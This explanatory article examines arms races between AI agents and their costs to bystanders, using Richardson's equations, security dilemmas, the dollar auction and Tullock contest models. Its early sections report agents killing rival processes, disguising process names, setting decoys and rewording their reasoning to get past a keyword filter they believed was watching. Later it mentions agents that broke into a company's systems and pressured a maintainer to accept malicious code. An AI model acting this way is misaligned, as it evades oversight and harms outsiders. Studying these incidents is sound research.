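# Arms races between AI systems and their effects on bystanders

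## What is an arms race between AI systems, and who counts as a bystander?

Suppose two software agents run on the same server, and each must keep its own program running. When one takes extra processor time, the other slows down, so it takes extra time too. Soon both spend most of their effort countering each other, and neither program runs better than it did at the start. Another customer, who rents space on the same server, now has a slow website.

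An arms race between AI systems is a contest in which the systems use more and more resources in response to each other because success depends on being ahead of the rival. The term comes from the study of states that build up weapons against one another. Biologists use it for parasites and hosts, and it also fits the long struggle between people who write computer viruses and companies that make antivirus software. With AI agents, the software itself can now choose the next move, and it can use money, computing power and access to other people's systems to carry it out. The customer with the slow website is a bystander, and whether bystanders lose by such a race is a separate question from whether the race happens.

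Something close to the server case has already occurred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a group of Mythos 5 agents solving math problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several agents in the same work directory, where they shared files and a cap on requests to an outside service. Many of the agents shut down the processes of others in their directory and tried to protect their own. They launched processes under disguised names, set up decoys, and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates. Anthropic saw this in only one instance and calls such episodes very rare. Some agents also wrongly assumed that a keyword filter had read their reasoning and stopped them, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it.

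An *agent* is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and uses *principal* for the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. A *resource* is anything an agent can use or hold, including computing power, money, energy, and access, such as administrator rights on a machine. The *prize* is what the rivals compete for, which in the server example is processor time. In a *contest*, rivals use up resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get those resources back. *Escalation* is an increase in effort or force in response to a rival's effort or force.

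### Three tests for an arms race

Plenty of rivalry between programs falls short of an arms race, and three tests pick out the cases that qualify.

In an arms race, success has to depend on relative position. To keep its program running, an agent on the server needs more force than the other agent has, however much that is. Each side also has to raise its effort in response to the other's. Two agents that both use more power this week because they have more work are not escalating. Finally, much of the added effort has to cancel out, leaving the rivals in roughly the same position as before but with fewer resources. How much cancels out can vary, and it is hard to check from outside because that requires guessing what would have happened if both had done less.

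*Digital Red Queen* (2026) describes a laboratory version of an arms race. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. A large language model starts with one warrior and evolves a second that defeats it, then continues in further rounds, with each new warrior responding to earlier ones. The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Only relative position matters in a match, but it is less clear that the two sides' efforts cancel out, since a warrior from a late round may also be a better program in general. Core War has almost no bystanders, but the paper forecasts that similar dynamics will appear as more language-model systems interact in the real world.

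Ordinary competition fails the cancelling test. When two translation services compete for a customer, only one wins, but their efforts produce better translations. Real cases often mix ordinary competition with an arms race. On a crowded server, one agent might improve its program by rewriting it to run faster, while another writes a script to kill its neighbour's process without improving anything.

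Depleting a *common pool*, a limited supply where what one user takes is lost to the others, fails the test of relative position because no agent is rewarded for having more than another. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such a pool runs out. Each agent's payoff rises with the amount it requests, no agent tracks the total, and the requests together exceed the system's capacity. In the paper's example, five agents, for image, text, video, code and voice, request computing power from one server. One way to tell a common pool from an arms race is to imagine removing the other agents. An agent at a common pool would request as much as before, whereas an agent in an arms race could drop most of its effort because it would have nobody left to compete against.

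Many agents independently making the same choice can look like an arms race from outside. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that queried the system 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests for each accepted job. The paper presents this as an example of similar agents making the same choice in the same situation. If none of them was reacting to the others, it was not an arms race, because an arms race requires participants to respond to each other.

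The phrase "AI arms race" more often refers to companies or countries competing to build the most capable AI. The competitors are organisations of people rather than AI systems, and they put their effort into research, chips and staff. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing an earlier account of competitive pressure as mostly about firms and states. The two kinds of race can also differ in who is harmed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It assumes a danger that falls on all players alike, and contrasts this with the conventional case, in which all the harm falls on a third party.

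A company upgrading its trading agent because a competitor did is a borderline case. The race is between companies if people made the decision, but between AI systems if the agent bought the extra computing power on its own initiative to beat another agent that had done the same.

### A game with a third payoff

A small game shows why both agents escalate even though both would do better if neither did. The prize is worth 10, and each agent either restrains itself or escalates. If both do the same, they split the prize evenly. If only one escalates, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. An agent's payoff is its share of the prize, minus 2 if it escalates. In each cell of the table, the first number is agent A's payoff, the second is agent B's, and the third is the bystander's gain or loss compared with the case where both agents restrain themselves.

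| | B restrains | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5, 0 | 1, 7, −2 |
| **A escalates** | 7, 1, −2 | 3, 3, −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too and 7 by escalating. If B escalates, A gets 1 by holding back and 3 by escalating. An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does, so A's best response is to escalate in either case. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for B. Both escalate, and each gets 3. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which every player's action is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing its action alone. An agent that held back alone would get 1 instead of 3.

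The table also shows a race step by step. Both agents start at 5. When A escalates, A rises to 7 and B falls to 1. B then escalates too, which leaves both at 3. Each agent still has half of the prize, but together they have used up 4 units on efforts that cancelled out. A lone escalator takes 4 units of the prize from its rival, so neither agent would start the race if escalating used up more than 4 units.

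A and B make the same choices whether the bystander loses 4, loses nothing or gains. The bystander's payoff is therefore an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that no single definition is universally accepted, but that harmful externalities are generally understood as uncompensated costs to third parties that market prices do not reflect. Each agent that escalates reduces the bystander's payoff by 2. If the agent had to compensate the bystander for that loss, escalating would cost it 4 in total and leave it no better off.

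If the only change is that the bystander gets +2 when both agents escalate, the agents still escalate, because their own payoffs are the same, and they still waste 4 units. The three payoffs then add up to 8, compared with 10 under restraint, and the bystander would have to gain more than 4 for the race to raise the total. But the bystander would now lose 2 from a *truce*, an agreement between the rivals to stop escalating.

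Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that falls short of the Pareto frontier. An outcome falls short if another would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from 3 and 3 to 5 and 5 is such an improvement if only A and B are counted. If the bystander is also counted, and gets +2 from the race, the move makes the bystander worse off unless the rivals hand over part of what they save.

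A price war is a fairly natural example of a conflict that benefits outsiders. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight selling agents had identical wholesale prices, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, after one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. A price war would have hurt the sellers and helped their customers. It is an imperfect example of an arms race, though, because buyers receive the money that sellers give up, while nobody receives the computing power that two agents use up to hold each other off.

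### Bystanders, owners and users

A bystander, or outsider, is a person or group that is affected by the race but is neither a rival nor a rival's owner or user.

Owners and users can also lose a great deal. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders, in some runs two of them conceded to the third and dropped the work their users had asked for. But an owner or user chose to run the agent, stood to benefit if it won, and can usually switch it off, so their losses belong with the rivals' payoffs in the table. That choice may be limited, since a person who gives an agent a job has not necessarily agreed to a fight over it, but a bystander did not make even that choice.

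Economists sometimes speak of externalities among racers, which makes the distinction between racers and bystanders less clear. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a model of people who adopt AI, includes an "arms-race externality". Wider use of AI raises the standard against which everyone is compared. Everyone would prefer less use overall, but each person has a reason to keep up. The people harmed in that model are also in the race, whereas the third customer on the server is harmed and has no agent to respond with.

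The effects on bystanders vary widely in scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) mentions both the overall carbon footprint of running AI agents and the local consequences of what an agent does for its user. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives the example of competing reservation algorithms that make phantom bookings. Someone who runs no such algorithm, tries to book by telephone and finds nothing left is clearly a bystander. A saver whose pension fund uses a trading agent is harder to classify. The saver probably doesn't know about the agent and has no say in whether the fund uses it, but is closer to a user than to an outsider because part of the agent's profits goes into the pension.

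A bystander's loss counts against a race only if the race caused it. This can be hard to establish, a difficulty that the zero in the table's first cell doesn't show. For electricity and water, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI's demand is difficult to separate from that of other data centre and cloud use. Agents trying to outdo each other account for only part of AI's demand, and no meter records that part separately.

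Groups of agents can also harm outsiders without any rivalry. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Cooperative AI Foundation research strategist Will Anderson, discusses OpenAI agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also discusses Anthropic agents that coordinated while one pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The company and the maintainer were outsiders whom the agents targeted. But the agents were helping each other, so these incidents provide evidence about collusion and little about arms races.

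### Harm, little effect or gain

There are three possible effects on outsiders to test. They may lose, as in the first version of the game, but only if the race consumes or damages something they also need, such as bandwidth, electricity or server space, on a scale that matters to them. They may be barely affected, as with a contest inside a simulated computer or a fierce race between two agents with small fixed budgets, however much of those budgets it wasted. Or they may gain, because the rivals' efforts lower a price or leave behind something other people can use.

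The agents in the game behave identically under all three answers, so evidence that agents escalate does not favour any of them. The answers differ in where the resources come from and where they end up. More than one answer can apply to the same race. When two selling agents undercut each other, one bystander might be a shopper who pays less, and another might be a household whose power bill rises because of the data centre that runs the agents.

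## Why would each side keep answering the other?

In the game with three payoffs, each agent decides only once whether to escalate, but two agents on a server could respond to each other thousands of times, escalating a little each time. The race might settle at a modest level or keep growing until one agent runs out of resources.

The best-known model of this process comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) compares the influence of Richardson's equations on the study of arms races with that of supply and demand equations on economics.

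### Richardson's equations

Let x be the first side's level of arms and y the second side's. Richardson assumed that they change over time like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is how fast x is rising, and it has three parts. The reaction term, ky, makes the first side arm faster the more arms the second side has. The fatigue term, −ax, slows the first side's arming as its own arms increase, because arms cost money to keep. The constant g is grievance, a reason to arm that doesn't depend on either side's level of arms. It is negative if the first side is content. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles as k, a and g.

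At the balance point neither level changes, so both right-hand sides equal zero. The second equation then gives y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting this into the first equation and multiplying by b gives abx = klx + kh + bg, so

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

The two sides stay near this point only if ab is greater than kl. If the first side adds one unit of arms, the second eventually responds by adding l/b units, and the first then eventually adds another kl/(ab) units. When ab is greater than kl, this is less than the original unit, so the responses shrink and die out. When kl is greater, each round is larger than the last.

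*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the formal proof. Distances from the balance point grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. This equation always has two real roots, whose sum is −(a + b) and whose product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance fades, but if ab is smaller, one root is positive and the disturbance grows.

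The table shows three races in which a = b = 1, g = h = 1, and both sides start from zero. Only the strength of the reaction differs.

| Reaction (k = l) | Level at time 10 | Level at time 20 | Level at time 50 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | Settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 17 | 64 | 1,474 | Grows without limit |

With no reaction, each side would settle at a level of 1. A stable race can still be expensive, since a reaction of 0.9 makes both sides spend ten times what they would alone. With a reaction of 1.1, the balance point is −10, and the two sides move away from it. Once their levels are large, they double about every 7 time units.

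Richardson tested the equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He treated the two alliances as equals and found a good fit with k − a at about 0.73 a year and a starting level of about £195 million. Spending above that level was roughly £4, £10, £20, £44 and £94 million in successive years, roughly doubling each year.

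The fit is close, but it rests on four data points. Smith notes that the same growth could also come from a country's internal politics, with no reaction to a rival, or from two countries responding to a third. Later studies have found only limited support for stable equations of this type. Such equations fitted India and Pakistan fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

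### What the terms mean for software agents

For software agents, x and y could be processor time or money spent per hour. Reaction depends on how often an agent checks on its rival and how much it adds each time. Grievance is the amount an agent would keep adding even without a rival, because it has work to do.

Speeding up both agents equally doesn't make a stable race unstable, but it does make an unstable race grow faster. If both agents do everything ten times as fast, all the constants grow tenfold and the balance point stays where it was. Once under way, the third race in the table takes about 140 time units to grow a millionfold, which could be 140 seconds or 140 years depending on the unit.

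The price of compute works as fatigue if an agent cuts back as its bill rises. A budget cap is different because it has no effect until the agent reaches it. If each agent in the third race has a cap of 50, both reach it after about 18 time units and stay there, with neither ahead. The rivals might also buy so much compute that its price rises. That would slow them down, but a bystander who rents compute would pay the higher price too.

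Adding agents can upset a balance that holds for every pair, as Smith mentions for three countries. If each agent has a fatigue of a = 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival, any two agents settle down. Three agents do not, because each reacts to two others, and the total reaction of 1.2 exceeds its fatigue.

Delay can also upset the balance. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which both sides respond to past spending levels. With a = b = 1 and k = l, the balance holds only if the lag is shorter than π/(2(1 + k)), or about 0.83 time units when k is 0.9. With a longer lag, each side overshoots and corrects too late, and the swings get wider. This depends on each side responding late to its own spending as well as its rival's. If each side knows its own spending at once and learns only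 its rival's late, the balance holds for any lag as long as ab is greater than kl.

In another version of the model, each side reacts to the gap between them, K(y − x), and the race always settles. For two equal sides, it settles at g/a, the level each would choose alone. An agent that wants to close a gap is easier to satisfy than one that wants to lead, so this result is less of a problem than it may seem for a definition of arms races that depends on being ahead. If each agent aims for 10 percent more than its rival has, the reaction becomes K(1.1y − x), and the race escalates without limit once K is more than ten times a. Britain followed a somewhat similar rule before the First World War, when it aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

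### Reflexes and choices

The main objection to Richardson's model is that nobody in it decides anything. Richardson accepted this, and said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An agent that compares its options could see where the race leads and hold back, so it matters whether such agents would escalate too.

In the earlier game, a *prisoner's dilemma*, each agent does better by escalating, whatever the other does. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) shows that a race can start even without that temptation. The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose each side likes mutual restraint best, arming alone second, mutual arming third, and being the only one unarmed least. Each side's best response is then to match the other. Two sides that both want peace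 may still arm, because each fears being the only one unarmed.

Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, if both countries built their railways, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. It still recommended building, because the outcome would be much worse if only Russia built. The memo did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

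According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones and whether defence or attack has the advantage. An agent that locks its own files threatens nobody, but one that runs a script to kill competing processes gives its neighbour good reason to respond, even if it only wants to protect its work. When defence takes fewer resources than attack, each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it, and the race settles. This is close to Richardson's condition, but here it follows from what the two sides want.

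### How a small doubt spreads

Jervis thought such races depended partly on leaders failing to understand the security dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that fully rational players can end up in one too.

Two players each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs c, which varies between players, and each player knows only their own c. A player who builds alone also gains a small amount μ, and a player who doesn't build when the other does loses d, which is more than any possible cost. Players with c below μ always build, but they are rare, and everyone else would prefer that nobody built.

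Suppose building is worth d = 10 to a player if the other player builds and μ = 0.4 if the other doesn't, and that the cost of building is spread evenly between 0 and 8 across players. The 5 percent of players with costs below 0.4 always build. If p is the chance that the other player builds, building pays for anyone whose cost is below (1 − p)μ + pd. When p is 5 percent, that limit is 0.88, and 11 percent of players have costs below it. Raising p to 11 percent raises the limit to 1.46, which covers 18 percent of players. Repeating the calculation gives 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and then everyone. The only equilibrium is one in which both players build for certain, even though only 5 percent of players would build regardless of what the other did.

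The doubt doesn't always spread this far. It reaches everyone if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, where F(c) is the share of players with costs of c or less. Evenly spread costs always meet this condition. But if almost all of the other 95 percent had costs between 6 and 8, hardly anyone would have a cost just under 0.88, and the chain would stop at the first step. Both players building would still be an equilibrium, but not the only one. The chain also doesn't start if both players know one player's preferences, which might be easier to arrange for a program with readable instructions than for a government.

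Talking can help even when players are free to lie, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the most aggressive and the most peaceful players send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. After two hostile messages, both players hold back, because each knows the other isn't one of the most aggressive players, who always build. After two friendly messages, the peaceful players take a small risk and hold back too. If aggressive players are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

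The argument depends on each side responding to toughness by getting tougher. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström also cover the opposite case, in which one side's toughness makes the other back down.

### The dollar auction

Both players in that game choose once, at the same time. The economist Martin Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described a trap that bidders enter one bid at a time. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing.

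Suppose bids go up in steps of 5 cents. Ann bids 5 cents, hoping to gain 95, and Bob bids 10. When Ann reaches 55 cents against Bob's 50, the two bids add up to more than the dollar, so the auctioneer makes a profit. Later Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob bids $1. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) explains that Ann loses 95 cents if she quits, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins, so she bids. Bob would then lose $1 if he quit, but only 10 cents if he won at $1.10, so he bids too.

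Each of these steps looks sensible, because the trailing bidder commits 10 more cents for a chance at a dollar. But the bidder is assuming the other person will stop, when that person has the same reason to continue.

Bidders who think further ahead can avoid the trap, as Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 for bidders with limited budgets that both of them know. Suppose each has $2.50. A bidder who already stands at $1.55 would raise to $2.50, since the extra 95 cents buys a dollar for certain. The rival can foresee this, so a bid of $1.55 effectively wins. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would pay 95 cents more to reach $1.55, so a bid of 60 cents also effectively wins. The first bidder should therefore open at 60 cents and the second should drop out, leaving the first with a profit of 40 cents. Wolfgang Leininger likewise found in 1989 that rational bidders need not escalate.

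O'Neill's solution requires each bidder to know the other's budget and to trust the other to do the same calculation, so two agents with secret budget caps couldn't use it. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) analyses the original game and finds many equilibria in which two bidders compete away everything they could have gained. The auctioneer doesn't collect more than a dollar on average in any of them, although Shubik had conjectured otherwise, so regular overbidding needs another explanation.

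### Escalation in people and language models

One psychological explanation is *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan because one has already invested in it. In a classic experiment by Barry Staw, people put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave a version of this task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model first invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between them.

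On its own, o4-mini gave a failing division less money on average if it had made the first investment itself ($4.65 million) than if a predecessor had made it ($5.18 million), which is the reverse of what people do. A successful division got about $14 million in both cases.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 99.2 percent of trials as equal partners, and in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other advised. These numbers warrant some caution because the paper's overall average split of the money doesn't match its averages for the two groups. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. But the executive's stock options also depended on that division, so the choice may have reflected self-interest more than bias.

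None of these tests included a rival. The two copies worked for the same company, so the study is about sticking to a bad plan and offers little evidence about how a model responds to an opponent.

*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,395 participants played 30 rounds of a live auction modelled on Shubik's, for a prize of 100 points. Both bidders paid their own bids. Some participants faced another person, and others faced one of two neural networks trained on the bids of 206 human pairs. The researchers separately varied what they told participants about the opponent, without lying.

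Half of the pairs had an average closing price of 50 or less, while 14 percent averaged more than the prize was worth. Participants couldn't lose real money, which probably made them more willing to bid high. Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, regardless of who the opponent really was. Mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points, and just calling the opponent "an AI" had no detectable effect.

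These descriptions changed how often people raised their own bid while ahead, but not how often they responded when behind. These raises made up a little over half of what a typical participant added to the price. This fits neither Richardson's equations nor Shubik's trap very well, since a bidder who raises while leading isn't answering anyone. But bids passed the value of the prize mainly through responses, as in the dollar auction.

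Prices were about 9 points lower against either network than against a person, but both players finished with a profit in only 5.1 percent of pairs with a network, compared with 14.9 percent of human pairs. Some of the human pairs did this by taking turns to win at low prices. Ferraz and Houf attribute the difference to training, because both players had profited in just 28 of the 206 pairs that the networks learned from.

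## How much do rivals spend when only relative effort counts?

In Ferraz and Houf's auction, 3.8 percent of pairs averaged at least twice the value of the prize. Richardson's equations can't explain this figure because they don't include a prize, and the dollar auction has too many equilibria to give a single prediction. Economists who study contests calculate how much effort the prize is worth to each rival. This also gives an estimate of how much of a resource the rivals take from everyone else.

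### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model in 1980. Two sides compete for a prize worth V. Side 1 uses x₁ units of effort, side 2 uses x₂, and each unit costs c whether or not the side wins. Side 1 wins with probability

x₁^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)

The exponent r, the contest's *decisiveness*, sets how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. A side that uses 10 percent more effort than its rival wins 52 percent of the time at r = 1, 55 percent at r = 2 and 72 percent at r = 10.

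Side 1's expected payoff is its chance of winning times V, minus its costs, cx₁. It should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly c. Differentiating with respect to x₁ gives the condition

rV · x₁^(r−1) · x₂^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)² = c

The two sides are identical, so suppose both use the same amount, x. The left-hand side then simplifies to rV/(4x), and each side uses

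x = rV/(4c)

units, which cost it rV/4. With V = 100 and c = 1, each side spends 25 at r = 1. It wins half the time, which is worth 50 on average, so it keeps 25. At r = 2 each side spends 50 and keeps nothing. *Rent dissipation* is the share of the prize's value that the rivals use up in competing for it. Here it equals r/2, so the rivals burn half the prize at r = 1 and all of it at r = 2.

The formula works only for r up to 2. At r = 3, each side would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and would do better by spending nothing. Tullock's calculations included such cases, in which the two sides together spend more than the prize is worth. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, recall that Tullock found them "intellectually fascinating" but of little practical use. In equilibrium, the two sides together cannot spend more than the value of the prize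 on average, because each can spend nothing and get zero.

At r = 1, the best response to a rival's effort is √(Vx₂/c) − x₂. If V = 100, c = 1 and the rival starts with 1 unit, the best response is 9. The rival's best response to 9 is 21, and the next steps are 24.8 and 25, where the escalation levels off. In Richardson's equations, each side arms faster the more its rival has, whereas here the best response to 49 units is only 21, and the best response to 100 is zero.

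### What changes the total

Doubling the prize doubles spending but leaves the wasted share unchanged. Higher decisiveness raises both spending and the wasted share. The effects of the other two conditions, the number of rivals and how evenly matched they are, need a little more explanation.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) gives the solution for n identical rivals at r = 1. Each uses (n − 1)V/(n²c) units of effort, so together they spend a share (n − 1)/n of the prize's value. For a prize worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Four rivals spend 75 in total, and ten spend 90, although each of the ten spends only 9.

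When r = 1 and the rivals have different unit costs, c₁ and c₂, their best responses satisfy Vx₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and Vx₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Dividing one equation by the other gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so both sides spend the same amount of money. Adding them gives a total of V/(c₁ + c₂) units. If V = 100 and the unit costs are 4 and 1, the weaker side uses 4 units and wins one time in five, while the stronger side uses 16. Each spends 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 when both unit costs were 1. The total number of units falls from 50 to 20.

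*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the same contest for any number of rivals. When three rivals value the prize equally, the one with the highest unit cost stays out if that cost is at least the sum of the other two's unit costs, so a weak newcomer may have no effect on the contest.

They also show how an owner of several agents can make them fight harder by misreporting the prize. In one example, the owner's two agents have unit costs of 10 and 3 and face an outside rival with a cost of 9. If both agents know the true value, one of them wins 82 percent of the time. The owner can raise this to 91 percent by overstating the prize to the higher-cost agent and understating it to the lower-cost one, which also raises total effort by about 11 percent.

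### The harm to outsiders

Suppose each unit of effort harms outsiders by e. At r = 1 two equal rivals use V/(2c) units between them, so the total harm is

eV/(2c)

With V = 100, c = 1 and e = 0.2, the harm is 10. If c falls to 0.1, each rival still spends 25, but this now buys 250 units. Together they use 500 units, and the harm rises to 100, equal to the value of the prize. The rivals' own payoffs don't change, so their accounts wouldn't show the added harm.

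The table compares this with the other changes, one at a time.

| Change | Units used | Money spent | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two rivals, V = 100, c = 1, r = 1) | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Prize rises to 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Decisiveness rises to 2 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Four rivals | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| One rival's unit cost rises to 4 | 20 | 32 | 4 |
| One rival's unit cost falls to 0.25 | 80 | 32 | 16 |
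| Both unit costs fall to 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 100 |

In two of the rows, one rival's costs are four times the other's, and the rivals save 18 in both. But outsiders are better off only if the gap opened because one rival's costs rose. If it opened because one rival found cheaper compute, the rivals still waste less money, but their race does more damage to outsiders.

All this assumes that harm depends on the number of units used, not the money spent. That is reasonable when a unit is something physical that reaches outsiders directly, like a request to somebody's website or a second of processor time on a shared machine. It is less reasonable for electricity. If compute gets cheaper because new chips need a tenth of the power, e falls to 0.02 along with c, and the harm stays at 10 because it depends on the ratio of e to c. If outsiders lose mainly because the rivals bid up the price of compute,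 the harm depends more on spending, which stays the same when units get cheaper.

The formula also treats every unit as equally harmful. A website might handle the first 400 requests without trouble and crash at 500, so the harm would stay at zero through the first 400 and be very large by the 500th.

When e is negative, the formula measures a benefit. Sheremeta notes that a planner may want more spending in research races, because research helps people outside the race. If each unit were worth 0.2 to outsiders, the fall in c would raise their gain from 10 to 100.

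### When the highest effort always wins

As r grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort is certain to win, however small its lead, and neither side gets its effort back. This limiting case is called an *all-pay auction*. In the simplest version, the rivals choose their effort once, without seeing each other's choice.

No fixed level of effort can be an equilibrium. If both sides used 40 units, either could win for certain with 41, and if both used 100, either would prefer zero. Both sides must therefore choose their effort at random. With V = 100 and c = 1, each picks a level between 0 and 100, with all levels equally likely. A side that uses x units wins with probability x/100, so its expected winnings are x, the same as it spends. Every level gives an average net gain of zero, so neither side can do better by favouring one. Each side spends 50 on average, so their combined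 average spending equals the value of the prize, and in half of all cases they spend more than 100 between them. The average harm to outsiders is eV/c, twice that in the raffle.

Unevenness matters even more here. If one side's unit cost is 4, it will never use more than 25 units, so the other side can win for certain by using slightly more than that. In equilibrium, the weaker side spends nothing three-quarters of the time, and average total spending falls from 100 to 25.

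Software agents might often compete by trying one candidate solution after another and submitting the best. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses such a race. Each of N players pays c per random draw, decides when to stop, and submits a value. The highest value wins a prize W. In equilibrium, players keep drawing until they get a value in the top Nc/W of the distribution. With two players, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per draw, that is the top 2 percent, so on average each player makes 50 draws and the two together spend 100, the full value of the prize.

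A draw right at the cutoff is the worst that anybody submits, so it never wins and is worth nothing. A player who is indifferent between submitting it and searching on must therefore expect to gain nothing from searching on either. This holds whatever the players are searching for and however the values vary. The total doesn't depend on the number of players either, because ten players would accept the top 10 percent and make 10 draws each, which again adds up to 100.

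If a draw costs 0.1 instead of 1, the two players accept only the top 0.2 percent of draws and make 1,000 in total. If each draw harms outsiders by 0.2, their losses rise from 20 to 200. Outsiders might also benefit because the winning entry is better than before, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

The result holds only if players can make unlimited draws. If each can make at most 10, two players can't spend more than the cost of 20 draws, and most of the prize's value is left after subtracting their spending. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also assume a fixed prize, though they acknowledge that an AI laboratory tuning its models earns more from a better result and that several laboratories can profit at once.

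### Races that burn only part of the prize

Rivals sometimes want to look strong to somebody else. An agent that sells its services might run an expensive public demonstration only to show that it can afford one. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026), the share of the reward wasted on such displays is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality and σ measures how quickly the cost of a display falls with true quality. If doubling perceived quality doubles the reward, and doubling true quality halves the cost of the same display, then β and σ are both 1 and half the reward is wasted.

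The formula doesn't include the size of the reward or the difficulty of the display. If displays become ten times cheaper, and their cost rises in proportion to their size, agents make them ten times bigger and spend the same. As in the Tullock result, outsiders face more units for the same money. Frankel and Kartik also find that waste rises with the number of competitors and falls with the number of prizes. In one special case it equals (N − 1)/N, as in the raffle. They measure waste against a world in which everyone's quality is visible for free, so some of it may be justified by the useful information it provides.

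Rivals don't always waste more in a fiercer contest. Sorokin and Matros study *suppression*, the degree to which extra effort by the side that is ahead weakens the effect of the other side's effort. At first, more suppression makes a lead more valuable, so both sides try harder. Beyond a certain level, there is no longer a predictable equilibrium, so the rivals randomise and their average effort falls. With one set of values from the paper, the rivals waste 25 percent of the prize with no suppression, 50 percent at the peak, and 25 percent again when suppression is twice as strong as at the peak.

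This peak comes from a formula that Sorokin and Matros chose partly because it is easy to solve. The formula breaks down when suppression is extreme. For that case they recommend the all-pay auction as a better model, in which the rivals' spending uses up the entire value of the prize.

Long races can also discourage the side that falls behind. Take a best-of-three match for a prize of 100 between equal sides, in which each battle is a raffle. They spend 33 in total on the first battle. The winner of that battle then has 75 at stake in the second and the loser only 25, so their total spending drops to 19. If the loser of the first battle wins the second, the sides are level and spend 50 in total on the last. On average, they spend 64 over the whole match, which is more than in a single raffle but well below the value of the prize.

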